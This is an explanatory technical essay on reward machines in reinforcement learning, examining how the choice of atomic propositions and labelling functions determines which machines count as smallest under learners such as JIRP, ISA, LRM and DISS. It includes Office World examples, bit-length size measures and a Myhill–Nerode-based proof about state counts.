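# How the choice of atomic propositions decides which reward machines count as simple

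## What is a reward machine, and where do its propositions come from?

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that computes the rewards of a reinforcement learning agent. Its input at each step is a short list of facts about what has just happened, such as "at the coffee machine" or "at the office", and its state records the agent's progress through a multi-stage task. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea. Researchers have since written reward machines by hand, learned them from an agent's experience and generated them with language models. In most of this work, a person decides beforehand which facts can appear on the list.

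In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Its environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′) that gives the agent a number after each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The members of S are called *raw states* here because a reward machine has states of its own. A raw state is the state of the environment as the simulator or the sensors deliver it.

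In this model the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. Many ordinary tasks do not fit this model. Suppose a robot should fetch coffee and then go to the office. It should be rewarded for arriving at the office only if it has already been to the coffee machine, and its current position does not show whether it has. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove described the same difficulty in *Rewarding Behaviors*, long before reward machines existed. Their robot should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for coffee earlier. Adding variables to the state that record the relevant history solves the problem, but Bacchus and colleagues observed that finding a good, small set of such variables takes considerable cleverness. They derived the variables automatically from formulas of temporal logic. A reward machine uses an automaton to record the relevant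 history. Below, a *task* is any rule that assigns rewards to histories of raw states and actions, whether or not the rule needs memory.

### The definition

Start with a finite set P of *atomic propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about a step. P is the *vocabulary*. A *label* is the set of propositions that hold at one step, so a vocabulary of n propositions allows 2ⁿ different labels. The *labelling function* L : S × A × S → 2^P takes a step, consisting of a raw state, an action and the raw state that follows, and returns its label. (In the 2018 paper L looked only at the raw state.)

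Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, then define a machine over P by five components:

- a finite set U of machine states,
- an initial machine state u₀ in U,
- a set F of terminal states, which may be empty if the task never ends,
- a transition function δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F, which gives the next machine state,
- a reward function δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ, which gives the reward.

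When the agent moves from s to s′ by action a while the machine is in state u, the machine moves to δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and the agent receives δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Diagrams show each transition as an arrow marked with a *guard*, which is a logical formula over the propositions, and a reward. An arrow marked ⟨office ∧ ¬decoration, 1⟩ applies when the label L(s, a, s′) contains "office" and lacks "decoration", and it gives a reward of 1.

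The agent chooses its actions based on the pair (s, u). The reward is Markovian again over these pairs, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, work without change. A reward machine can represent anything that regular expressions can describe, including sequences, loops and conditions, but its memory is finite, so it cannot count without limit how often something has happened.

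Toro Icarte and colleagues call the version above a *simple* reward machine. In their general version, the machine outputs a reward function over raw steps, so one machine state is enough for any Markovian reward, whatever the vocabulary. In the simple version, rewards can depend on raw steps only through their labels. Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that if a task gives reward at one raw state and the labelling function has no event for that state, no such machine can give the correct rewards, even though the task needs no memory. Methods that learn machines from traces generally look for the simple kind, and from here on "reward machine" means that kind.

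### A run in Office World

The standard small test environment is Office World, a grid of rooms from the 2018 paper. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version 12 squares wide and 9 high, where the agent moves up, down, left or right and stays put if it walks into a wall. Some squares carry a mark, and the vocabulary has eight propositions, one for each kind of mark: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four locations called A, B, C and D. The agent breaks a decoration by stepping on it. The label of a step contains the mark of the square where the agent arrives, or nothing if the square is bare. Each square has at most one mark, so only nine of the 256 possible labels ever occur, and the empty label is by far the most common.

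The coffee task in the 2020 paper pays 1 for bringing coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. Its machine has two machine states and an end:

- In u₀ (no coffee yet), "coffee" leads to u₁ and pays 0. "Decoration" ends the episode and pays 0. Any other label leaves the machine in u₀ and pays 0.
- In u₁ (coffee in hand), "office" ends the episode and pays 1. "Decoration" ends it and pays 0. Any other label leaves the machine in u₁ and pays 0.

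Parac and colleagues give a four-move history that completes the task. In their convention, the machine also reads a label for the starting square, so four moves give five labels.

| Step | Action | Raw state | Label | Machine state, before → after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (4, 6) | { } | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 1 | left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right | (4, 6) | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
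| 3 | down | (4, 5) | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | down | (4, 4) | {office} | u₁ → end | 1 |

At steps 0 and 2 the agent is on the same square with the same empty label. Moving down twice from there earns a reward of 1 at step 2 but would have earned 0 at step 0, because the machine is in a different state.

Steps 2 and 3 show the opposite case. Their raw states differ but they have the same label, so the machine receives the same input at both steps. Because δᵤ and δᵣ take a label and never a raw state, two steps with the same label lead from any given machine state to the same next machine state and the same reward. By induction, two histories with the same sequence of labels earn the same rewards from every machine over that vocabulary, however many machine states it has.

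The Office World map has two coffee machines, and both produce the label {coffee}. Suppose the coffee from one is bad and the task should reward only coffee from the other. No reward machine over the eight propositions can express that task unless the agent happens to pass another marked square that reveals which coffee machine it used. Adding a ninth proposition that distinguishes the two coffee machines would solve the problem.

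### Who supplies the vocabulary

The labels therefore have to carry enough information. Parac and colleagues require that the rewards and the end of the episode can be worked out from the sequence of labels, though they also allow the current raw state to be used. A labelling is *sufficient* for a task if the task's rewards can be computed from label sequences. For example, the same eight propositions are sufficient for fetching coffee but not for fetching it from the right machine.

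The designer usually settles all this before any learning starts, even when the machine itself is unknown. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) uses the agent's own experience to search for a machine, but P and L are inputs to the search, and the paper lists a finite set of detectors, which serve as the machine's vocabulary, as a requirement. The method learns how to connect the propositions but does not test whether they were the right ones.

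Building the detectors takes work. Krug and Neider complain that the user has to write a labelling function for each environment and task, and that it should be generic enough to support many tasks but specific enough for the one at hand. Their example task, in a modified Office World, is to visit the left inner office, then the right inner office, then return to the start, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Their map marks the two inner offices E and F, which are not among the original eight propositions. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) point out that detectors also often need access to the environment's internal state, which a robot with a camera does not have. Most learning methods assume a perfect labelling function, but detectors make mistakes, and Parac and colleagues warn that these errors lead to learning the wrong machine.

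Recent systems use AI models for parts of this work. According to Parac, Ardon and colleagues, the system in *ARM-FM* (2025) implements its labelling function from the environment's source code. Their own system, RM-VLM, prompts a language model with descriptions of the tasks. The model writes one set of propositions for all the tasks, then a machine for each. A second model, which takes both images and text, determines from pictures when each proposition holds. No engineer picks the vocabulary by hand, but it is still in place before the agent begins to learn its policy. A few methods go further and learn the propositions together with the machine, including the one in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026).

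### Consistent machines, and why there are always several

A learner that does not know the reward machine has to infer it from recorded episodes. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, define a *trace* as the sequence of labels from one episode paired with the sequence of rewards. A machine is *consistent* with a set of traces if, given the labels from any trace in the set, it outputs exactly the recorded rewards. The term also covers traces of raw states when a method learns without labels. Parac and colleagues use a similar test. They sort traces into those that reached the goal, those that hit a dead end and those that ended before reaching either, and they call a machine valid if it finishes each trace in the matching kind of machine state.

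The algorithm of Xu and colleagues keeps a hypothesis machine and trains the agent as if that machine were correct. Whenever an episode produces rewards that the hypothesis would not have given, the algorithm adds the trace to its collection, infers a new machine consistent with the whole collection, and starts training again.

Many reward machines can be consistent with the same trace. The trace in the table has labels { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office} and rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The coffee machine above is consistent with it, but so is a machine that ignores coffee and gives a reward for any arrival at the office. A second episode can rule out this office-only machine. If the agent walks straight down from the start to the office, the labels are { }, { }, {office}, but the rewards are 0, 0, 0.

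But other rivals fit both traces. One rewards reaching the office from the fifth label onwards, with or without coffee. Another rewards coffee followed by the office and has no rule about decorations, because neither episode went near one. For the same reason, the traces don't show how bad breaking a decoration is. The 2020 machine ends the episode with reward 0, whereas *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides by Alechina and Logan, gives a reward of minus infinity for the same accident in an Office World machine for delivering both coffee and mail. The coffee machine would still fit both traces with that penalty. These rivals are illustrations and don't come from a published experiment, but each defines a different task, and an agent trained on the wrong one would walk through the decorations or wait until the fifth step.

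More episodes would eliminate these particular rivals, but not all rivals. Suppose the longest recorded episode has n labels and the task can run longer than that. We can take any consistent machine and add a step counter that runs up to n, so that the new machine behaves like the old one until the counter is full and gives a reward of 7 on every step afterwards. The counter needs only finitely many extra machine states, so the result is still a reward machine, and it agrees with every record because no record is long enough to reach the change. Any number could replace 7, so there are infinitely many consistent machines, and recording longer episodes only delays the step at which they differ.

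The prefix tree is automata theory's standard example of a machine that is consistent with its data but useless. It stores every recorded sequence as a branch, with shared beginnings merged, and attaches the recorded outputs. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, notes that such a tree can be built for any finite sample, but that it grows linearly with the sample and does not generalise to new sequences. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016) studies machines that produce outputs much as reward machines produce rewards. Since a consistent machine can be useless, it treats consistency as only the first requirement for a learner, and also judges the learned machine by its size and its accuracy on traces held back from training.

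Some samples are rich enough to identify the right automaton, but only for a learner that is already biased towards it. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) describes an algorithm for which every target automaton has a finite sample such that, given that sample or any larger consistent one, the algorithm returns an automaton equivalent to the target. The prefix tree also fits that sample, so only the algorithm's way of choosing among candidates excludes it.

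Some of the surplus is harmless. Xu and colleagues point out that several machines can encode the same reward function because they differ only on label sequences that the environment never produces, such as "coffee" and "mail" on a single square of Office World. Toro Icarte and colleagues give another kind of example in *Learning Reward Machines*. In their cookie domain, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for eating it. They draw three machines that give identical rewards but differ in what their states record about where the cookie might be. The machines that matter are those that give different rewards on histories the agent could produce but has not produced yet. To choose among them, a learner needs a preference beyond the data, usually for the smallest consistent machine.

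The thesis to be tested is that the choice of vocabulary acts as an unstated prior over tasks, favouring some over others before any data arrive, because it decides which tasks have small machines. If so, changing only the vocabulary, while keeping the environment, rewards and learning method fixed, can make a learner settle on a different task.

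## How do learning methods decide that one machine is smaller than another?

Published learning methods use different definitions of "small". Some count only machine states, some also restrict the transitions, and one well-known method caps the number of states and then optimises something other than size. The definition determines whether a change of vocabulary can alter which machines count as simple. For example, a new proposition that shortens a guard makes no difference to a learner that counts only states.

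### The fewest states

JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies), the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, alternates between training the agent and inferring a new machine. It measures a machine's size by the number of states. At each inference, it looks for a consistent machine with the fewest states, which Xu and colleagues describe as an Occam's razor strategy. Guards and transitions do not count toward size, and the definition has no rule for breaking ties.

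Deciding whether any machine with at most k states fits the traces is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. To find a smallest machine, the exact version of JIRP uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. JIRP starts with k = 1, builds a formula that has a solution exactly when some k-state machine fits the traces, and raises k until the solver finds a solution.

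The proof that JIRP converges to an optimal policy depends on this minimality and on episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of raw states and |A| is the number of states in the true machine. Office World has 108 squares, so the bound exceeds 10³³ steps even for a one-state machine, while the experiments there used episodes of 1,000 steps.

They also used a faster learner that doesn't guarantee the smallest machine consistent with the traces. It builds the prefix tree of the traces, then merges pairs of states one at a time, keeping each merge that leaves the machine consistent with the traces. If a label never followed a given state in the traces, the learner sends that transition to a sink state with a fixed, arbitrary reward, so part of the learned task comes from a programmer's default rather than the data.

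### States first, then rules

*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) introduced ISA, a learner with a finer measure of size. ISA learns a *subgoal automaton*, which is in effect a reward machine with one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for failure. The automaton gives a reward of 1 when it reaches the accepting state. ISA passes the traces to ILASP, a general-purpose system that searches for the smallest set of logical rules that accounts for a set of examples.

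ILASP works with a fixed set of machine states and minimises the number of rules that connect them. Each edge needs one rule to define it and one more for each literal (a proposition or its negation) in its guard, so an edge with the guard office ∧ ¬decoration needs three rules. An outer loop sets the number of states, starting with the initial, accepting and rejecting states and adding another whenever ILASP finds no automaton that fits. ISA therefore minimises the number of states first, then the number of rules among automata with that many states.

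The search also needs a limit on how many edges may lead from one state to another, which *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) calls κ (kappa). Each edge carries a single conjunction, so κ caps the number of alternatives that a guard can join with "or". Capping literals instead would be awkward, because nobody knows in advance how many literals two guards need to exclude each other. The automaton that ISA returns has the fewest states only for the chosen κ. In the Office World tests, κ was 1, and the minimal automata had four states for the coffee task, six for delivering coffee and mail, and six for visiting A, B, C and D in order.

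With this cap, the number of states can depend on the vocabulary. An example that is not in either paper is the task "pick up coffee or mail, then go to the office". With κ = 2, three states are enough: nothing in hand, something in hand, and done. With κ = 1, the automaton needs four states, because no single conjunction is true at both the coffee and mail squares but false at a bare square, so holding coffee and holding mail need separate states. If we add a proposition "item" that is true at both kinds of square, one edge with the guard "item" replaces the two alternatives, and three states are enough again. Without the cap, adding "item" would not save a state.

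The smallest automaton can also encode the wrong task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show an Office World grid in which the agent never reaches the office without coffee, so the minimal automaton for that grid rewards reaching the office and ignores the coffee. They addressed this by training on many random grids, 50 in the Office World tests, without changing the size measure.

Propositions that a task does not use don't make an automaton larger under ISA's measure, since they need not appear in any guard, but they still slow learning. In the coffee-and-mail task, the 2019 paper compared the full vocabulary with one that held only the relevant propositions. The smaller vocabulary cut the number of examples needed by 46% and the time spent computing automata by 92%. The target automaton was no smaller, but the learner had fewer irrelevant propositions to rule out.

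Some learners add a preference that size measures don't capture. ISA's tests collapsed each run of identical labels into one label before learning. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) and Shehab and colleagues offer a related constraint as an option for use when the designer knows that repeated labels carry no information. The designer can be wrong about this. In the first test task in the JIRP paper, a car must stop for exactly one time step at certain crossings. A legal stop produces one "stopped" label and an illegal two-step stop produces two, so collapsing repeated labels would make the two stops identical. JIRP used the full sequence, and in a typical run it learned a machine that agreed with the intended one on every label sequence the car could produce.

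### Where the smallest machine is useless

JIRP and ISA both search for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards or outcomes in the traces. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that this can be the wrong aim, using their cookie domain as an example. The agent presses a button in an orange room, which makes a cookie appear at random in a green or a blue room, and it earns a reward for eating the cookie. All three rooms open onto one hallway. The agent sees only the room it is in, so it has to remember what it saw elsewhere.

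The vocabulary has seven propositions. Four give the agent's location, and the other three are true when a cookie is in the same room, when the agent has just pressed the button, and when it has just eaten a cookie. The reward arrives exactly when this last proposition, "ate a cookie", is true, so a machine with a single state can output a reward of 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise. This machine predicts every reward correctly and no machine can be smaller, but its one state stores no information, so an agent in the hallway that relied on it could not tell whether a cookie was waiting or which room to try. The machine can be this small only because the vocabulary includes "ate a cookie". Without that proposition, it would at least have to remember whether a cookie had been in view a moment before.

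One alternative is to choose the machine whose best policy earns the most reward. In the cookie domain, three states are enough for the best policy, which is to press the button, try the blue room, then try the green room. But comparing candidates this way requires computing an optimal policy for each one, which Toro Icarte and colleagues considered too much computation.

They judge machines by prediction instead, and call a machine *perfect* if the current observation, the machine state and the action predict the next observation and reward as well as the entire history does. The perfect machine they draw for the cookie domain has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. Any optimal policy for a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem.

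Testing this condition directly would require a predictive model of the observations, which may be images. LRM, their learning method, tests a weaker condition on labels. It chooses the machine that solves

minimise Σᵢ Σₜ log |N(xᵢ,ₜ, L(eᵢ,ₜ))|, subject to |U| ≤ u_max,

where

- i runs over the traces and t over the steps of each trace,
- eᵢ,ₜ is the agent's experience at that step (an observation, an action and the observation that follows), and L(eᵢ,ₜ) is its label,
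- xᵢ,ₜ is the machine state at that step, which starts at u₀ and follows the transition function δᵤ,
- N(u, σ) is the set of labels that came directly after label σ, anywhere in the traces, while the machine was in state u,
- |N(u, σ)| is the number of labels in that set,
- U is the set of machine states and u_max is the largest number allowed.

A uniform guess of the next label from N would be correct with probability 1/|N|, and log |N| is the negative logarithm of that probability. The sum is low when the machine state narrows down which labels can come next.

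Counting the possible next labels under the rules of the cookie domain shows how this favours memory. Suppose the agent is in the hallway. With the one-state machine, six labels can follow: hallway, orange, green, green with a cookie, blue, and blue with a cookie. With the four-state machine in its "cookie in the green room" state, only four can follow, because the green room must contain a cookie and the blue room cannot. That step's contribution to the score LRM minimises falls from log 6 to log 4, which favours the larger machine.

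Within the ceiling u_max, having fewer states does not improve a machine's objective score. The published tests used ceilings of 5 and 10 states. With 1,000 steps of data in the cookie domain, the best average objective fell from 12.6 with the lower ceiling to 6.5 with the higher one. Four states are enough for a perfect machine, so the extra states were probably fitting chance patterns in the small sample. With a million steps, the best averages were 26,462.6 and 26,461.7, so the larger ceiling barely improved the objective.

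LRM's objective does not include rewards, which are set afterwards to the average observed for each machine state and label. The objective does not measure machine size either, but it still depends on the choice of propositions because it counts labels. The machine does not need to predict anything the propositions leave out, so a hidden force that pushes the agent around without changing which labels can follow which would leave the objective unchanged.

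*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* instead avoids the trivial one-state machine by learning from an agent's policy and deriving negative examples from it. A single negative example is enough to exclude that machine. The method also caps the number of states.

### From size to a prior over tasks

A learner that returns the smallest consistent machine acts as though small machines were more probable to begin with. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, turn this into an explicit probability. Their method, DISS, infers a task from one or two demonstrations. It encodes each candidate automaton φ as a string of bits, takes the length of the string as size(φ), and gives φ a probability proportional to

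exp(−size(φ) − θ · h(φ)).

Here h(φ) is the *surprise*, which is high when an agent pursuing φ would have been unlikely to produce the demonstrations, and θ sets how much surprise counts relative to size. In the experiments, the learner lists the first 20 consistent automata in order of size and draws one at random, with smaller ones more likely. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also distinguish a concept, the set of behaviours that count as success, from its representation. Size is a property of the representation, so the same concept can be short in one format and long in another.

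Before any data arrive, each machine M has weight 2^(−size(M)), so every extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no machine's code is the beginning of another's. When the data are traces with exact rewards, inconsistent machines get weight zero and the rest keep their relative weights, so the most probable machine is the smallest consistent one.

This is a prior over machines, but the thesis concerns tasks, which are rules about raw states. The labelling function connects them. (The rest of this derivation is not in the DISS paper.) Write M∘L for the task that results from labelling every step with L and feeding the labels to M. The weight of a task T is then

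W(T) = Σ 2^(−size(M)), summed over all machines M for which M∘L = T.

The sum is needed because machines that differ only on impossible label sequences define the same task. If an engineer rewires the "coffee" detector to respond to the mail square, the machine for "coffee, then office" keeps its code, size and weight, but that weight now counts toward the task of delivering mail.

If no reward machine satisfies M∘L = T, the sum is empty and T has weight zero. This happens when the task is to fetch coffee from the good coffee machine but both coffee machines produce the same label. More data cannot raise the weight, because any likelihood multiplied by zero is zero. Once two traces have the same labels but different rewards, no reward machine is consistent with both, and JIRP's exact search would raise k forever. LRM would instead average the rewards. If half the deliveries used the good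 coffee, its reward machine would give a reward of about 0.5 for each delivery, which is never the correct reward.

### Counting in bits

The prior needs a size in bits, and a number of states does not supply one. The number of different machines grows so fast with n that the weights 2^(−n), added over all machines, have an infinite sum. A simple code that does work stores the transition table. A machine with n states over a vocabulary P has a row for each state and a column for each of the 2^|P| labels, and each entry names one of n states, which takes log₂ n bits. The total is

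n · 2^|P| · log₂ n bits,

leaving aside the rewards and a short header that gives n. Three states over two propositions take 3 · 4 · log₂ 3, or about 19 bits. Two states over five propositions take 2 · 32 · 1 = 64 bits. The two-state machine is smaller by number of states, but the three-state machine is 45 bits shorter, which makes its weight about 35 trillion times as large.

The reversal occurs only because the vocabularies differ. With P fixed, the table gets longer as n increases, so the table code and the state count rank machines in the same order. The choice between these measures therefore doesn't affect the ranking when the vocabulary is supplied, but it can when someone is choosing between vocabularies or a method learns the propositions along with the machine.

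Most entries in such a table are self-loops, so a shorter code can list only the transitions that change the state. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for such a code. Besides a header and a list of accepting states, each listed transition adds log |Σ| + 2 log m to the code length, where Σ is the set of labels and m is the number of states. The first term encodes the label, and the second encodes the two states that the transition connects.

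Even when the vocabulary is fixed, this code can rank two machines in the opposite order from the state count. With Office World's nine labels, a three-state automaton for "coffee, then office" has two transitions and takes about 13 bits. A two-state automaton for "reach any of these six kinds of marked square" has six transitions and takes about 31 bits.

The coffee task shows how much an automaton's size depends on the measure. On a map where no square has more than one mark, the task's automaton has four states, if success and failure are separate states, and four transitions that change the state. The automaton of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues has a fifth transition, straight from the start to success, because their random grids can put coffee and the office on the same square. The table compares the size of the four-transition automaton under a vocabulary of only coffee, office and decoration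 with its size under all eight Office World propositions. The figures are calculated from the definitions above, not taken from the papers.

| Size measure | Three propositions | Eight propositions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine states | 4 | 4 |
| Rules, as ILASP counts them | 10 | 10 |
| Listed transitions, at most one proposition true at a time | 24 bits | about 29 bits |
| Full table, without rows for the two end states | 32 bits | 1,024 bits |

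Adding five irrelevant propositions adds nothing under the first two measures, about five bits under the third and 992 bits under the last. Most of those 992 bits are for labels that never occur, such as one that puts a decoration and the office on the same square. Whether irrelevant propositions make a task "more complex" therefore depends on the measure.

In one published experiment, changing how the learner represented tasks changed what it learned. Lauffer and colleagues reran a DISS test in which two demonstrations in a windy grid illustrate a task. The task is to reach a recharging tile, avoid lava, and, after touching water, dry off before recharging. The original learner represented the task as a single automaton, which allowed an order of visits that the task forbids. The new learner represented it as several automata that must all accept, and recovered the task exactly.

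This example covers one task in one small grid, and it changed the format of the machine while keeping the propositions the same. With the new format, there may also be no single smallest machine. A pair of three-state automata has the same total number of states as a pair with two and four, and Lauffer and colleagues treat neither pair as smaller. Their search returns every solution that no other solution beats, and code length in bits is then needed to choose among them.

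## Can a different labelling change how many machine states a task needs?

The coffee automaton has four states whether the vocabulary holds three propositions or eight. This is one case of a general rule for learners that count only states, such as JIRP. Suppose two labellings are both sufficient for a task, both label each step independently of earlier ones, and any raw step can follow any other. Then the smallest reward machine for the task has the same number of states under both. The proof below is a derivation from textbook automata theory, not a published result about reward machines. Real environments nearly always restrict which steps can follow which, and some vocabularies break the other two conditions, so the rule rarely guarantees equal state counts in practice.

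### One state for each kind of history

The proof uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which gives the size of the smallest automaton without constructing one. As *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) explains, an automaton that accepts or rejects words doesn't need to distinguish two words if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same verdict. Malkin (2024), in *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications*, calls a continuation that gives different verdicts a *distinguishing extension*. Two words are in the same class if they have no distinguishing extension, and the smallest automaton has exactly one state per class.

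Reward machines need a version with rewards in place of verdicts. Call two histories equivalent if every continuation earns the same rewards after one as after the other. Rewards already paid don't matter, so a continuation must have at least one step. If a task can end, we can treat the end as a state that pays 0 for ever. The theorem then has two halves:

- A correct machine needs at least one state per class. Two histories that lead to the same state earn the same rewards from then on, so histories from different classes must lead to different states.
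- One state per class is enough. Use the classes themselves as states. From the class of history h, let step x lead to the class of hx and pay whatever the task pays for x after h. The choice of h within the class makes no difference, because equivalent histories earn the same reward for x and remain equivalent after it.

Xu and colleagues note that a reward machine is a special case of a Mealy machine, which produces an output on every transition. *On level-transitivity and exponential growth* (2016) describes how to shrink such a machine. The procedure groups the states that give the same output for every input, then splits any group whose members lead to different groups, repeating this step until nothing splits. Each remaining group becomes one state.

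Suppose an agent has four actions, which take it straight to the west coffee machine (w), the east coffee machine (e), the office (o) or a bare corridor (n). It can choose them in any order and repeat them. The agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving at the office with coffee from either machine, which it hands over there, and 0 for anything else. The next visit to the office therefore gives 1 after histories such as w, we and en, which leave the agent with coffee, and 0 after n, wo or no steps at all, which leave it without. The step o is a distinguishing extension for these two kinds of history. No continuation separates histories of the same kind, so there are two classes and the smallest machine has two states.

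### The proof

T(h) is the reward that the task gives on the last step of history h, and L(h) is the sequence of labels along h. The labelling is sufficient if T(g) = T(h) whenever L(g) = L(h). N is the number of classes of raw histories, which by the theorem equals the number of states in the smallest machine that reads raw steps directly.

*A machine that reads labels has at least N states.* Any correct machine over labels becomes a machine over raw steps if it responds to each raw step x as it responds to L(x). The new machine has the same states and gives the same rewards, so neither machine can have fewer than N states. Textbooks call this construction an inverse homomorphism. Aanjaneya (2012), in *Homomorphisms and Efficient State Minimization*, writes it as δ_B(q, a) = δ_A(q, h(a)), where h is the relabelling, and keeps the states, the start state and the final states unchanged. Sicard-Ramírez's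 (2024) slides *closure properties of regular languages*, which follow the textbook by Hopcroft, Motwani and Ullman, list the inverse homomorphism among the standard operations that turn one regular language into another.

*Some machine that reads labels has exactly N states.* Start from the N-state machine that reads raw steps. Let x and y be two raw steps with the same label, let u be any of the machine's states, and let h be a history that leads to u. Then hx and hy have the same label sequence, so x and y earn the same reward in u. For every continuation z, hxz and hyz also have the same label sequence and earn the same reward. So hx and hy are equivalent, and x and y lead from u to the same state. Since this holds for every state u, we can mark the machine's transitions with labels instead of raw steps. If L never produces some label, the transitions for that label can be chosen arbitrarily.

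The smallest machine over labels therefore has N states, and N is defined without reference to L. If N is infinite, no sufficient labelling gives a finite machine. The table shows the coffee example under four labellings. The last column gives the number of literals in the shortest guards for the two transitions that change the state.

| Propositions | w | e | o | n | Smallest machine | Literals |
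|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| west, east, office | {west} | {east} | {office} | { } | 2 states | 3 |
| coffee, office | {coffee} | {coffee} | {office} | { } | 2 states | 2 |
| p, q | {p} | {q} | {p, q} | { } | 2 states | 6 |
| coffee | {coffee} | {coffee} | { } | { } | none | none |

The labelling with p and q is deliberately awkward. Picking up coffee has the guard (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q), but the machine still has two states. If "coffee" is the only proposition, the office and the corridor get the same label, so no machine is correct.

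The proof allows any formula as a guard. If each edge can have only one conjunction as its guard, as in ISA's Office World tests, the p, q code needs a third state, for the same reason that "coffee or mail" needed an extra one. A similar restriction may also explain a finding that seems to conflict with the theorem. Krug and Neider report that first-order reward machines, whose guards can refer to whole sets of objects, often need fewer states than ordinary ones. But if such a guard depends only on the current facts about finitely many objects, an unrestricted formula over the same facts can replace it without adding a state, so the saving must come from a limit on the ordinary machine's guards or from a difference in the facts supplied.

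### The coarsest sufficient labelling

The proof also shows how much a sufficient labelling can leave out. Two raw steps are interchangeable if, in every state of the N-state raw machine, they lead to the same next state and give the same reward. A labelling that gives two steps the same label exactly when they are interchangeable is sufficient, because the raw machine can run on it. Every other sufficient labelling makes at least these distinctions, because the second half of the proof showed that steps with the same label under any sufficient labelling are interchangeable. If there are k groups of interchangeable steps, log₂ k propositions, rounded up, are enough to label them.

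In the coffee example the groups are {w, e}, {o} and {n}, which is the labelling with "coffee" and "office".

A more general version of this result comes from software testing. In *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement*, Howar, Steffen and Merten (2011) learn a model of a program by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. A person first sorts the inputs into groups, and the algorithm initially treats each group as a single letter. If two inputs c and c′ from one group give different final outputs between the same earlier inputs p and later inputs d, the four are a *witness*, and the algorithm splits the group. They prove that any starting grouping has a single coarsest refinement under which the program behaves deterministically. The algorithm ends at that refinement if it can check its model against the program perfectly. If every input starts in one group,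 the refinement is the coarsest sufficient labelling.

A witness consists of observed outputs, which for a reward machine are rewards, so the coarsest sufficient labelling can be found only once the task is known, or while a learner is discovering it. Suppose only coffee from the west machine counts. Going to the east machine then has the same effect as going to the corridor, and the groups become {w}, {o} and {e, n}. Each version of the task has two states and three groups, but the coarsest labelling for either one is insufficient for the other, so a vocabulary that serves both has to separate all four places.

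A labelling can be coarser still if it can change with the machine state. Isberner, Howar and Steffen extended the method to infer a separate grouping for each state. An agent without coffee only needs to tell {w, e} from {o, n}, and an agent with coffee only needs to tell {o} from the rest. An ordinary labelling function doesn't take the machine state as input, so it must make every distinction that matters in any state.

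### When the environment excludes some sequences

A reward machine has to be correct only on histories that can occur, and a labelling has to be sufficient only for those. For example, neither has to handle a history in which a robot jumps from one end of a building to the other or arrives with coffee it never picked up. Under this weaker requirement, two sufficient labellings can need different numbers of states.

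Suppose the simulator's raw state includes an inventory that shows whether the agent is carrying coffee. With the propositions "coffee" and "office", the machine still needs two states. If we add the proposition "carrying", which is true if the inventory contained coffee before the step, one state is enough, because the machine can give a reward of 1 whenever "office ∧ carrying" is true. All three propositions are memoryless, and both vocabularies are sufficient.

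The invariance proof fails here when it compares hx with hy. Let x be an arrival at the office with coffee in the inventory, and y an arrival without it. In the smaller vocabulary, both have the label {office}. No possible history can be followed by both x and y, so the labelling can be sufficient even though x and y have different rewards.

Refining a labelling never increases the number of states a task needs, and the inventory example shows that refining can reduce that number. A labelling L′ refines L if the label L′(x) always determines L(x), so that L(x) = g(L′(x)) for some function g. Adding a proposition to the vocabulary always gives a refinement, with g deleting the new proposition. Given the smallest correct machine for L, we can build one for L′ that responds to each label ℓ′ as the old one responds to g(ℓ′). The new machine has the same states and gives the same rewards on every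 history that can occur, so L′ needs no more states than L. The finest labelling, which gives every raw step its own label, therefore needs the fewest states.

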